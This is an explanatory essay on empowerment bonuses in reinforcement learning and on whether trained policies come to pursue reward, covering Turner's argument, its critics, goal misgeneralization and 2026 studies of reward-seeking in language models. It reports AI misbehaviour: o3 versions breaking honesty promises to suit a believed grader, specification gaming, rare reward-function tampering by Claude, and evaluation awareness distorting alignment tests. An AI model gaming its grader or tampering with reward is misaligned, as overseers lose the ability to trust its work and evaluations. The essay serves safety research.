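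Ji and colleagues explain why this training is not empowerment maximisation, even though it maximises the mutual information between the skill and the outcome. Suppose every run starts in a dead end. A skill learner will become good at all the different things one can do from there, which raises its effective empowerment in the dead end. Its reward doesn't depend on whether another starting point would allow more. An agent that seeks empowerment as the formula defines it should first walk to a better starting point, such as a junction.

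Leibfried and colleagues made a similar distinction in 2019 between rewarding a policy for actions that are easy to infer from the next state and rewarding it for reaching states from which many next states are possible. They noted that the two rewards do not necessarily produce the same behaviour.

Skill learning provides a way to measure empowerment, though. If an agent can carry out many distinguishable skills from a state, its empowerment there is at least as high as the information those skills convey. Ji and colleagues based their method, SEE ("Skills Estimate Empowerment"), on this lower bound.

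### Two policies in one training run

SEE trains a *skill policy*, which supplies the estimate, and an *empowerment policy*, which learns to reach states where the estimate is high. In each training run, the empowerment policy acts for the first 100 steps. The program then records the current state and draws a random z, and the skill policy acts for the rest of the run, which lasts another 300 steps in the robot tasks and up to another 900 in the survival game Crafter.

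A critic for the skill policy learns how well the classifier will be able to recognise each skill from its later results. The program evaluates this critic for eight random skills that all start in the same state, and pays the average to the empowerment policy:

$$r(w) = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=1}^{8} Q_{\text{skill}}(w, a_k;\, w, z_k).$$

In this formula, a_k is the action the skill policy picks for skill z_k. w appears twice because it is both the current state and the state where the skill began. If the classifier and critic were exact, the expected value of this average would be a lower bound on empowerment.

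The second stage has to start where the first one ends. When Ji and colleagues trained both policies from the same starting state, the skills were still meaningful, but the empowerment policy did not reliably reach the centre of the ant's arena or the blocks in the gripper task. Practising skills only from the starting state apparently provides little information about the value of other states.

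The reward also changed during training. For the first 30% of training, Ji and colleagues left out a term that turns the classifier's score into a proper bound, because leaving it out encourages exploration. They then phased the term in and applied it in full for the last 20%. For much of training, the empowerment policy's reward was therefore not yet an estimate of empowerment in bits.

They also had to stop the estimator from rewarding trivial differences. In a continuous world, a sensitive enough classifier can tell skills apart by tiny changes in a joint angle, so the estimate rises even though the agent hardly does anything. Adding noise to the states given to the classifier and restricting its mathematical form reduced the problem. With a less restricted classifier, the simulated ant had higher estimated empowerment but behaved worse. The useless switches in the earlier example did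 increase the agent's empowerment, whereas here the estimate was unreliable.

### From moving blocks to building houses

In a task with a robot gripper and three blocks in a corner, Ji and colleagues computed empowerment over the positions of the blocks. The empowerment policy moved the gripper behind the blocks and kept it there, and the skill policy then knocked the blocks in various directions. Two older methods disturbed the blocks but did not keep the gripper near them.

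Crafter is a harder test that resembles a simple Minecraft. The agent has 17 actions and an observation of 1,345 numbers, and it must gather materials, make tools, eat, drink and deal with monsters. Empowerment here covers only the inventory, which the classifier receives as 12 numbers.

The game has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe. Ji and colleagues report that SEE reached 7 to 8 of them per run after a billion steps, without any reward for achievements. The best result they cite for an earlier method with intrinsic rewards is about 5.5.

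This comparison calls for some care because the count covers both stages of the run and so describes the two policies together. In one run shown in the paper, the empowerment policy collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword, and various skills then produced a furnace and a pickaxe and defeated an enemy. The training budget is also unclear, because the main text gives a billion steps and the list of settings in the appendix gives two billion. According to those settings, the program also ran nearly one uncounted simulator step for every counted one to train the classifier.

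A variant that left out the bounding term throughout did even better, with more than nine achievements, although its values no longer estimated a lower bound on empowerment. The achievement count therefore suggests that the agents do interesting things, but a higher count doesn't show that an agent maximises empowerment better.

The agents also made and used tools, avoided or killed zombies and skeletons, and early in training enclosed themselves at night in "houses" made of plants and crafting tables. Ji and colleagues show agents building such houses in selected episodes from all five training runs. They list house-building among the skills the agent carries out after the switch. If that is right, the skill policy built at least some of the houses, and it was rewarded for producing recognisable results, not for reaching states of high empowerment.

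Ji and colleagues compared the empowerment reward with a reward of one point for every step the agent survived, because a dead agent can do nothing and the empowerment reward might only have been an indirect reward for staying alive. The agent trained with the survival reward learned only survival skills, not the complex crafting. They give no figures for this comparison, but the difference is expected, because a survival reward is the same whether the agent's inventory is empty or full.

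### Which algorithm trained which network

In this work, "empowerment policy" refers to two kinds of network. For the ant and the gripper, Ji and colleagues used soft actor-critic (SAC) for both policies. SAC trains critics that predict future reward and an actor that turns the current state into a probability distribution over actions, but only the actor is needed to choose an action.

In Crafter they trained both policies with PQN, a form of Q-learning that has no separate actor. The network has a memory of earlier steps and outputs a *Q-value* for each action, which predicts the discounted reward that will follow. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, apart from a small share of random choices during training. For the empowerment policy the reward was the empowerment estimate, so the Crafter agent compares predictions of future empowerment each time it acts. They used a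 third algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), only to train the older methods that served as baselines.

The Crafter agent did not learn by the policy-gradient update given above, and its network does not map observations directly to actions. An argument about policies in which reward merely shaped habits therefore applies more directly to the ant than to the Crafter agent.

### What remains of the estimator when the agent acts

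If the estimator were deleted once training had finished and the parameters were fixed, some agents would act exactly as before, and others could no longer choose an action. The papers do not make this comparison, but their descriptions of how each agent selects actions are enough to tell which agents would still work.

The ant's actor needs only its own parameters, so the ant will still walk to the middle of the arena if the classifier, the skill policy and all the critics are removed. The pendulum controller that Zhao and colleagues trained also needs only its own parameters. Nobody programmed these networks to represent empowerment, though networks can learn calculations that nobody programmed.

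An agent with Q-values also still works after the estimator is deleted, but it relies on values learned from the estimator's output. Each Q-value combines the empowerment of many later states into one prediction, which can make the agent more far-sighted than a greedy planner. In the earlier example, an agent can stay in a place worth 3 bits or pass through a doorway worth 2 into a hall worth 6. With γ = 0.9, staying for good has a value of 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, while leaving has a value of 2 + 0.9 × 60 = 56. An agent that has learned these values leaves, whereas the greedy planner stays. The agent with Q-values also needs less computation to choose, because it only compares two stored numbers.

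*From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) compares a simple example of such an agent with one that learns its policy using a world model. Both act in grid worlds and can turn left, turn right or move forward. The main map has walls, deadly lava and slippery ice, and the agent starts in a corner room with a narrow, dangerous exit.

The "tabular" agent counts what has followed each action in each state. From these counts, it computes one-step empowerment with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm and uses the result as the reward for updating a table of Q-values. It keeps computing empowerment while it learns, but it chooses each action by looking up the highest Q-value in the table.

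Over 10,000 steps, this agent stayed in its starting state. Its model initially treats every next state as equally likely, so untried places probably seemed to offer no control, as they can to a planner. In a familiar cell without ice, three actions lead with certainty to three different results, so empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. An agent rewarded for information gain, meaning improvements to its model, explored most thoroughly but often slid off the ice into the lava. When Mantiuk and colleagues added the two rewards together, the agent explored most of the map and avoided the ice once it had learned that it could not control its movements there.

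Mantiuk and colleagues' other agent uses DreamerV3, a system that learns a world model from images. The model has an encoder, which compresses what the agent has seen into a short description of the state, and a predictor, which forecasts the next description from the current one and an action. DreamerV3 trains its policy largely on sequences generated by this model. Finding the best probing distribution took too much computation, so they assumed random actions. Their reward is therefore the information that random actions convey, which may be less than the empowerment.

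With this reward alone, the agent explored its starting room but did not get through the exit. In simpler maps where nothing changed at random, it settled far from walls and lava or near its starting point. Where walls or balls moved at random, it kept moving to preserve its influence. Mantiuk and colleagues then gave the trained agents new maps and rewarded them only for the task. Training with empowerment had prepared agents better for the unpredictable maps, while training with novelty or information gain had prepared them better for the predictable ones. The two agents differ in their senses, reward formula and amount of training, so none of the contrasts between them can be attributed to how they choose actions.

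When the Dreamer agent acts, the encoder, which is part of the world model, describes the present state, and the policy samples an action based on that description. The agent does not use the predictor to compare the outcomes of different actions. It also does not compute empowerment, so removing the reward calculation at this stage would not change its choices.

Mohamed and Rezende's agent would stop working without its empowerment estimates. Training gave it a network that outputs empowerment in a single pass, which replaces the slowest part of a planner's calculation. At every step, the agent still needs that output for each state it might enter next, and a way to tell which states those are. It is a planner with a learned estimator. Like the ant, it is trained, but it uses empowerment values directly when it chooses actions.

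With training over, the four designs compute the following when they act:

| Design | Examples | What the agent computes to choose an action | Does it still need the estimator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | The ant and gripper of Ji and colleagues; the pendulum of Zhao and colleagues | An action, or probabilities of actions, from the observation | No |
| Action values | The tabular agent of Mantiuk and colleagues; the Crafter agent of Ji and colleagues | A prediction of discounted future empowerment for each action, of which it takes the highest | No |
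| Policy trained inside a world model | The Dreamer agent of Mantiuk and colleagues | A short description of the present state, then probabilities of actions | No |
| Agent that still plans | The agent of Mohamed and Rezende | The expected empowerment after each action, of which it takes the highest | Yes |

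## Reward as a training signal and not a goal

Training with an empowerment bonus changes how a policy acts, but the policy may not come to value the bonus, even though the training objective is to collect as much of it as possible. In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued that inferring what an agent wants from the reward it was trained on is a mistake about reinforcement learning in general, a view he summed up as "reward is not the optimization target".

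### Turner's argument

In a policy-gradient update, the reward determines only the size and sign of the change to the network's parameters. The rest of the change depends on how the network computed its action. Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a reward button each time it drops trash into a can. Each press makes the robot more likely to spot and grab trash in similar situations.

He first wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he corrected this, because it isn't true of policy-gradient methods in general. His revised premise is that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations, and so shapes the network's computations.

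This process does not automatically produce thoughts about reward. Turner compares two people eating pizza. One eats because she is hungry and the slice is in front of her, and the other eats because he expects the pizza to be rewarding. If the pleasure strengthens whatever led to the bite, only the second person becomes more inclined to act for the sake of reward. Turner allows that an interest in reward could arise in other ways, but he thinks it arises most directly when the agent already acts on thoughts about reward. The robot may later discover that the button changes its parameters. That knowledge alone gives it no reason to press the button, because training has strengthened its concern with trash and not a concern with being updated.

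Turner argues that selecting policies for high reward need not produce policies that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for whatever always accompanies reward. Suppose an agent gets reward if and only if it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Policies that seek reward, the goal or red objects will all score the same. He adds that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes without making this their main desire.

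It follows that a policy trained by reward need not value reward. Turner also predicts, more strongly, that deep reinforcement learning (the kind that trains neural networks) will not produce agents that value reward primarily and for its own sake. The premises above do not establish this by themselves. He supports it with a guess that an agent will come to care about other things, such as clearing trash, before it can understand the button. The agent would then refuse to press the button, because it could foresee that pressing it would make it care about the button instead and leave the trash where it is. He did expect capable agents to have some weaker, secondary interest in reward.

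To clarify what he is denying, Turner defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward with the task undone to completing the task without reward. The robot would be one if it regularly chose a button press with the trash still on the floor over a clean floor with no button press. The definition is about choices, so an agent can satisfy it without explicitly representing reward.

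Some theorems seem to contradict Turner, because they guarantee that certain learning algorithms converge on a policy that is optimal for the reward function. In one such algorithm, value iteration, a high reward in a distant state raises the estimated value of the states next to it, then of their neighbours, until the estimates lead the agent there from anywhere. Turner objects that real agents don't meet the theorems' conditions. If they did, he writes, an algorithm could force you to cross the world for a very rewarding drug that you had never tried. An agent that tried everything would soon destroy itself. Exploration can fall short even in a small grid world, where the tabular agent of Mantiuk and colleagues never left its starting state.

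### Which agents the argument covers

Turner later restricted the argument to training with model-free policy-gradient algorithms, such as REINFORCE and PPO, which learn without a world model. He expected to reach similar conclusions about model-based methods, and suggested that the key factor is probably how much of an agent's computation is spent on search at run time, when it compares possible futures before deciding.

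The two criteria classify some empowerment agents differently. The ant, trained without a world model, is close to the cases Turner had in mind. The Dreamer agent falls outside the stated restriction but, like the ant, doesn't search when it acts. The Crafter agent is harder to classify because it compares Q-values at every step but doesn't search through futures.

The argument does not apply to an empowerment planner. Its programmers wrote the comparison of empowerment values into the code that selects its actions, so its preference for empowerment did not come from reward, and nobody needs to ask whether training gave it the goal its designers intended. Turner also treats hard-coded planners as exceptions. His example is AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as choosing the actions with the highest expected reward.

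### The bonus, control and the things that go with control

Turner did not discuss empowerment, so applying his argument to an empowerment bonus extends it. A policy trained with this bonus might pursue the bonus number, which is the estimator's output. It might instead pursue control itself, the ability to bring about many distinguishable outcomes, or a feature that correlated with high empowerment in training, such as open space or a held tool.

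In the middle of the ant's arena, the estimator's output is high, the ant can reach many positions, and the walls are far away. These three conditions don't always occur together. A faulty estimator may give a high number where the agent can do little, and an agent sliding on a wide sheet of ice has open space around it but little control.

Turner's argument applies directly to the bonus, and it is stronger for the ant than for his robot, which could see its trainer's button. The ant senses its body and surroundings but not the estimator, which is part of the training program. The ant can affect the estimator only by moving into states that the estimator will score. An update could strengthen processing about the estimator only if the network already contained some, and the ant's experience includes nothing for such processing to represent.

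This argument doesn't rule out that the policy pursues control itself. If the estimator is accurate, a policy that worked out how much influence it would have in each state, and moved towards states where it had more, would earn a high bonus, and training would preserve that way of choosing. Turner expected trained agents to pursue something that had correlated with reward in the past, and control is one candidate. But there is no special reason to expect control rather than another candidate, because the designers' intent to encourage control does not affect the update.

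The same premises imply that a policy may learn to pursue something that correlates with control rather than control itself. In a bare room, a policy that habitually heads for open floor can earn the same bonus as one that estimates its own influence, in which case the reward favors neither. The open floor corresponds to Turner's red object. People who use his argument to show that a policy doesn't want its bonus therefore can't assume that it wants control instead.

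### Christiano's and Ngo's objections

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, agreed that learned policies probably don't purely optimise anything, but he rejected the conclusion about reward. He argued that once a system understands the world well, choosing actions that it expects to be rewarded will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, so training should favour the policy that aims at reward. The rewarded action sometimes differs from the one that best completes the task, even in ordinary training, because designers rarely manage to reward exactly what they want. Christiano also found it odd to suppose that training can't produce thoughts about reward unless the system already has them. Language models, for example, learned to process the meaning of words during training.

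Turner replied that updates do create new processing, but that they build on what the network was observing and representing when it acted. An agent rewarded for leaving a maze has to distinguish exits from walls, but it need not represent the memory location where its reward is stored, even if the number stored there rises at each success. He also thought that Christiano had given a reason to expect a certain outcome without explaining how it would come about.

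His other reply concerned exploration. Suppose an agent has learned to collect raspberries worth 1 point each, and a maze contains a blueberry worth 100. If the agent understands its own training, it can foresee that eating the blueberry would train it to seek blueberries, so it stays out of the maze and the training update never happens. Another commenter found this combination of abilities bizarre, arguing that an agent that can predict the update can also predict the 100 points. He bet that EfficientZero, a model-based learning algorithm, would go for the blueberry, but he didn't report testing this.

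Christiano's objection is strongest when the intended task and the reward visibly differ and the agent can tell what is being rewarded. With an empowerment bonus, the task and the reward differ wherever the estimator is wrong. A policy that exploited every such error would get more reward than one that sought control as intended. But the ant cannot work out in advance where the errors are, so it could only find them by chance and form habits that exploit them.

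*Physics of RL*, a 2026 essay with a toy model of this kind of selection, gives Christiano's idea a more exact form. Let p be the probability that a model reasons about reward in a given run, s its average reward when it does, and l its average reward when it relies on skills specific to the environment. Its expected reward is

$$J = p\,s + (1-p)\,l.$$

If p is a sigmoid function of an adjustable parameter x, so that x is the log-odds of reasoning about reward, then

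$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x} = p(1-p)(s-l).$$

Suppose s is 0.8 and l is 0.6. The gradient is about 0.002 at p = 0.01 and 0.05 at p = 0.5, which is about 25 times larger. Reasoning about reward therefore spreads slowly while it is rare. Meanwhile, at p = 0.01, the policy practises the specific skills in 99% of runs, and if l rises to equal s, the gradient towards reasoning about reward falls to zero.

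If reasoning about reward carries over from one environment to another and specific skills do not, varied training favours that reasoning, because the training updates towards it add up across environments. *Physics of RL* warns against taking the details of its model seriously. The model makes strong assumptions, since it sorts every run into one of two kinds and treats reward-seeking as a single quantity.

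The essay notes that much of the discussion could equally describe other patterns of reasoning, such as seeking power as a means to something else, and the point extends naturally to seeking control. In a single arena, a policy that habitually goes to the middle can soon earn as much as one that estimates its own influence, so there is little pressure to learn the estimate. Across thousands of worlds with different walls, tools and hazards, that habit would often fail, and a policy with a general sensitivity to control might earn more. This is a reason to expect control-seeking from some training programs more than from others, but it gives no comparable reason to expect a policy to seek the bonus number itself if the policy cannot represent that number.

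Richard Ngo, who has also written on AI safety, agreed that reward shapes an agent's motivations without defining them. But he thought Turner had stated the point far too strongly and had overestimated how many people got it wrong. Ngo argued that, in practice, improving the reward function is one of the best ways designers can steer what an agent learns. Turner replied that he had little idea which rewards produce which kinds of thinking, so he could not tell whether a change to the reward was an improvement.

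The ant's behavior somewhat supports Ngo's view, since the ant went to the ball once Ji and colleagues based the bonus on the ball's position alone. Turner's doubt still applies to what goes on inside the ant, because the result doesn't show whether it goes to the ball to gain influence over it or has just learned to approach balls.

### A learner inside the policy

Another objection is that even a correct account of the update doesn't determine what the trained policy does. A model-free algorithm can train a network that contains its own learning or planning algorithm, and that inner algorithm may optimise reward.

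The commenter who pressed this point used the example of two levers, of which only the left one gives a reward. A simple network trained with REINFORCE learns to pull left, and if the levers are swapped after training has stopped, it keeps pulling left. A recurrent network, which has a memory, can instead be given the history of its rewards and trained on many such swaps. Once trained, it pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times after a swap and then switches, even though its parameters are frozen. It has in effect learned to estimate which lever gives a reward and to act on that estimate. Knowing the training algorithm is therefore not enough to rule out that the trained policy pursues reward.

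That seems right, and Turner's premises don't exclude it. But in the example, a payout is both the reward and the whole task, so we can't tell whether the network would rather get the reward without doing the task than do the task without getting the reward, and Turner's definition depends on that preference.

The recurrent network also received its past rewards as input. An empowerment-trained policy that never receives its bonus as input would have to infer the bonus from something else. Such a policy could more easily learn an internal procedure for finding what it can control. For example, a policy with memory, trained in many rooms where a random half of the switches are disconnected, might learn to try each switch, detect which ones change something, and stay near those. It would be adapting to how much it can influence in a new room, even though nobody programmed it to do so and it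 never computes the bonus.

### What Turner withdrew and what he kept

Turner argued in 2022 that asking why an early agent wouldn't think about reward and have that thought reinforced is like asking why a robot that works in a blue room wouldn't come to care about blue walls. The comparison works for a robot that begins with no concept of reward, but it works badly for a language model, which has read a great deal about reward, training and reward-seeking AI systems before its reinforcement learning begins.

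Turner conceded this in a December 2025 essay. He withdrew the argument that reward-directed thoughts would come too late to be reinforced, and said he had not understood language models well enough. He also gave two other reasons why he now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. Models may have learned a stereotype of clever AIs as reward-seekers and may begin to conform to it, and giving a language model any chosen priorities, including reward, has proved easier than he expected.

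He kept three claims: the definition of reward does not make it the optimization target, reward functions do not represent goals in realistic settings, and systems trained by reinforcement learning won't primarily optimize the reward signal. The third is an empirical prediction, and he notes that the first two would still hold if it failed.

Turner wrote the essay mainly to answer people who thought that "reward hacking" had refuted him. He replied that the term covers two things. In *specification gaming*, a system finds an unintended way to produce output that scores well, for instance by writing the expected answers to a program's tests into the program. In *reward optimization*, a system tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the reward function so that it always returns the maximum. He thinks nearly everything observed so far is specification gaming.

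Turner's main evidence is an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude gradually towards modifying its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials, or about 0.02%. The result counts against a general readiness to tamper, but a model could also optimize for reward without tampering, by choosing actions because it expects them to be rewarded. Turner acknowledged that there was no experimental data on this, and that a model's written reasoning can't settle it either. A model that writes "To get higher reward, I should do X" might be stating a final goal or a means to some other goal, talking loosely about doing well, or repeating a phrase from human text.

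This distinction affects how to interpret the ant that Ji and colleagues trained with a less restricted classifier, which scored higher but behaved worse. This is specification gaming, and it could have come from updates that strengthened whatever movements the classifier overrated, without anything in the ant being directed at the estimate. The wording of Turner's 2022 definition might still allow one to call it a preference for reward without the task. His 2025 criteria are stricter. To count as a success against his prediction, a system must choose reward without the task over 70% of the time across diverse tasks, have come to do so through standard training, and try to influence the reward signal itself.

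Some readers doubted that the distinction matters much in practice, since a deployed system may have no reward signal to overwrite. Others pointed to awkward cases, such as a model that was told to make a program run fast and changed the timer to read zero. Whether that is tampering depends on whether the timer counts as part of the reward function or as one of its inputs. The same question would arise for an agent that could alter the sensor readings used to estimate its empowerment.

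### Evidence from language models in 2026

Later work has begun to fill Turner's gap in the data. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether changing what a model believes about its grader, the automated process that scores its output, changes what it does. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, one set for each copy, that described opposite grader preferences. They then gave both copies the same task. The copies should behave the same way if the model ignores its grader, but if it seeks reward, each should follow the preference described in its documents.

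They applied this to intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 that had been trained for capabilities but had received no safety training. In one test, a model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete a coding task only by breaking that promise. According to the documents, the grader and OpenAI's leadership wanted opposite things.

| Version of o3 | Promise broken when the grader is said to reward task completion | Promise broken when the grader is said to reward honesty | Difference |
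|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's 87% is close to its rate before it learned from the documents, so the documents did not teach it to break promises. Its behaviour changed when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions also followed the grader's preferences more on trivial matters of style, such as whether to use double quotes. Behaviour changed comparatively little over training when the documents contrasted two parties other than the grader. In another model, gpt-oss-120b, the average shift in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after training that rewarded cheating on tests.

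This is evidence against a broad reading of Turner's claim, on which reinforcement learning only strengthens task habits. It doesn't show that the models are reward optimizers in his sense, partly because the definitions differ. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on beliefs about it, whereas Turner's definition requires no representation. Their measure also doesn't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means, for example to avoid being modified. The models in these tests were also not trying to alter the reward signal. Both sides cite the same Anthropic experiment. Turner stresses how rarely Claude tampered, while Højmark and colleagues use it to support the possibility that a reward-seeker might try to take control of the reward process.

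Other results agree with those of the belief experiment. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a model came to favour hints about reward over direct instructions as its capabilities training went on. According to a comment on that work, the released o3 scored lower than the late-training version, possibly because of safety training in between. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, warn that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of alignment tests. OpenAI also describes how a model may correctly recognise a test of whether it refuses dangerous instructions, but wrongly conclude that obeying them earns reward.

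Even a model that adapts to its grader may not care about reward itself. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that if reward-seeking is plausible, several similar motivations are at least comparably plausible. Another Redwood Research analysis distinguishes the reward number stored in a log file from the reward used in training. An agent that raised only the logged number would get no reinforcement for it. The same distinction applies to an empowerment bonus, where "the bonus number" might mean a figure in the training records or the figure that scales the next update.

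In the debate around *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a critic also disputed the description "pursuing approval", arguing that Anthropic's Opus models act less like agents with a goal of satisfying someone than like agents obeying an overpowering urge. A researcher involved in the belief experiment replied that the models do adapt to what they think the grader wants. The experiment makes a fixed urge to finish tasks an unlikely explanation for late o3, because that urge should have persisted after the change of belief. It doesn't rule out an urge to do whatever seems likely to be rewarded, and whether such an urge differs from a desire for reward depends on what counts as a desire.

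All this evidence comes from language models that can represent a grader and hold beliefs about it. The ant, the pendulum controller and the Crafter agent are not language models, and their training included no text about estimators. For them, the evidence leaves Turner's 2022 argument against pursuit of the bonus number largely intact. If someone trained a language model with an empowerment bonus and it could work out how the estimator scored it, the o3 results would be a reason to take seriously the possibility that it would pursue the number.

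## What a trained policy may have learned, and how to test it

A policy that earns a high empowerment bonus may have learned any of several things that work equally well in its training environment. It may have learned a routine, such as walking to one particular spot. It may respond to a correlate of control, such as distance from the walls. Or it may have learned a general representation of control, meaning an internal quantity that tracks how many outcomes the agent can bring about, even in unfamiliar surroundings, and that influences the agent's actions.

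If the policy behaves the same way in all three cases, it also receives the same bonus, and watching it for longer in the same environment can't show which of the three it has learned.

Changing the environment can show what a policy has learned. If an experimenter moves the walls of the ant's arena so that its middle is somewhere new, a policy that has learned a routine will take the ant to the old spot. A policy that avoids walls will take it to the new middle, and so will one that represents control. To tell those two apart, the experimenter can cover the new middle with ice, on which the ant's legs have no grip. The wall-avoiding policy will still take the ant there, while the policy that represents control will keep it on firm ground.

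For the same reason, varied training should favour a general representation of control. A policy that relies on a fixed spot or on avoiding walls loses bonus wherever that rule fails. Training could still produce a collection of special rules, such as keeping away from walls unless the floor is ice, but the collection would have to grow with every new hazard, while one general representation would cover them all. Very varied training is therefore more likely to produce the general representation, though this isn't guaranteed.

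### Agents that ran past the coin

The closest experimental evidence comes from agents trained on ordinary task rewards. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents with PPO on simple video games with procedurally generated levels. In one game, CoinRun, the agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before.

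This kind of failure is called *goal misgeneralization*. The agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them for something other than what the training rewarded. In a capability failure, the agent no longer does anything sensible. Tests of empowerment-trained policies need to distinguish the two, because if an ant falls over in a new arena, we can't tell what it was trying to reach.

Langosco and colleagues also give a formal criterion. It compares two explanations of a recorded run τ. One supposes that the system is an agent pursuing some reward function R, and the other that it is a "device" d, a policy that optimises nothing in particular:

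$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

The weights η represent how plausible each reward function or device is beforehand. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and, on average, the agent explanation makes its runs more probable than the device explanation does. Because this criterion uses only behaviour, a policy could meet it by avoiding walls competently, without any internal representation of a goal.

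Agents in other games learned different kinds of mistaken goals. A simulated mouse that had always found cheese in the upper right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. When an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

In another maze, agents earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When the experimenters reversed the ratio, the agents routinely collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the surplus keys were useless. The agents had learned to value keys, which had been scarce in training, but an observer who saw only the test levels might have concluded that they liked to keep their options open.

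Even a clear failure can have more than one explanation. The CoinRun agent might have learned to move right or to approach the tall wall at the end of the level, and it took further experiments to support the first explanation. The agent's critic learned to treat a location as the source of reward, but its actor did not. So finding that an ant's critic tracked empowerment accurately would not show that its actor did.

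### How much variety is enough

In CoinRun, agents pursued the coin much more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which the coin could appear anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere. The agent in the cheese maze needed more variety. Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the region around the corner where the cheese could appear, and the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

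Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out when exceptions are too rare for training to rule out the wrong goal. They call a level *distinguishing* if a policy that pursues the wrong goal perfectly can lose more than some amount C of the intended reward. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share afterwards. If the total reward in each level is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, such a policy loses at most 1 in a distinguishing level and nothing in the others, so its average loss in training is at most α.

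Real training stops short of the best possible policy. If it can stop at any policy within ε of the best, and α ≤ ε, it can produce a policy with the wrong goal, which can then lose more than βC on average in use. For example, with α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 1 and C = 0.5, a policy that loses at most 0.01 in training can lose more than 0.5 on average in use. The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how often it does.

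Their experiments with a mouse in grid mazes measured the threshold. Ordinary training, which draws levels from a fixed distribution, needed about 10% distinguishing levels when the wrong goal was a corner, and about the same share in a version of the keys-and-chests task. It needed only about 1% when the wrong goal was a dish on which the cheese usually lay. A share that is enough for one wrong goal may therefore be too small for another.

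They also tested a way to get more out of rare levels. The *regret* of a policy π in a level θ is the amount by which it falls short of the best policy for that level:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta).$$

An adversary chooses the levels where regret is highest, and the policy trains on those. If policies can observe which level they are in, at least one policy has zero regret in every level. A policy whose highest regret is within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε in every level, and therefore in any mixture of levels it meets later. In practice, the adversary has to find the rare levels and estimate the best possible score in them. When 1% of levels were distinguishing, all the regret-based methods produced policies that found the cheese away from the corner. The strongest method, which edited levels and was given the best possible scores, still worked when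 only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. In the keys-and-chests task, the same method with estimated scores did worse than ordinary training.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels, but an empowerment bonus may not be. A learned estimator is likely to be least accurate where it has the least experience, in the rare rooms meant to separate control from its correlates. If it overestimates empowerment on ice, adding icy arenas teaches the ant to seek ice. Varied training favours a representation of control only to the extent that the estimator measures control correctly across those varied levels.

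### Curiosity and fun before control

The same problem arises with evolution. In his 2022 essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Jacob Cannell argued that human drives for knowledge, status, curiosity and even fun are instrumental subgoals or manifestations of empowerment. In a comment on the essay, Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who focuses on the brain's algorithms, pointed out two ways to read this. Perhaps genes make people want empowerment, and people learn during their lives that status and curiosity serve it. Or perhaps genes make people want status and fun directly, and such genes spread because status and fun tended to lead to empowerment, and empowerment to more descendants.

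Byrnes accepted the second account and strongly opposed the first. People and animals, he wrote, start doing things out of curiosity or for fun long before they could know that this tends to increase their empowerment. If so, they can't be doing them because they expect more empowerment. Cannell largely agreed, replying that organisms act *as if* they were maximising empowerment and that evolution had found various approximations to it. But he added that people learn the usefulness of money quite quickly, which suggested to him that they eventually also use more direct, learned approximations.

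The argument partly applies to frozen policies, though neither of them was writing about those. A policy that has never estimated its control could still have a habit of approaching switches, because switches were associated with a high bonus during training. Similarly, fear of heights, an example Byrnes gave elsewhere, protects people's future options without their having to calculate them.

The argument from timing is weaker for a trained network than for an infant, though, because an infant has no training history with switches. If a network approaches a row of switches in a new room before it has tried any of them, it may have learned to approach switches whether or not they work. Or it may predict that these will work, because nearly all the switches in its training did. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to let the network try the switches until it has evidence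 that they don't work, and then see whether it stays.

### Plans inside a network trained without a model

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) found that a policy trained without a world model can contain more than habits. The paper studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. A wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so it helps to think ahead. The agent was a recurrent network with three layers that ran three rounds of internal computation per move. It had trained on 250 million moves with a model-free algorithm.

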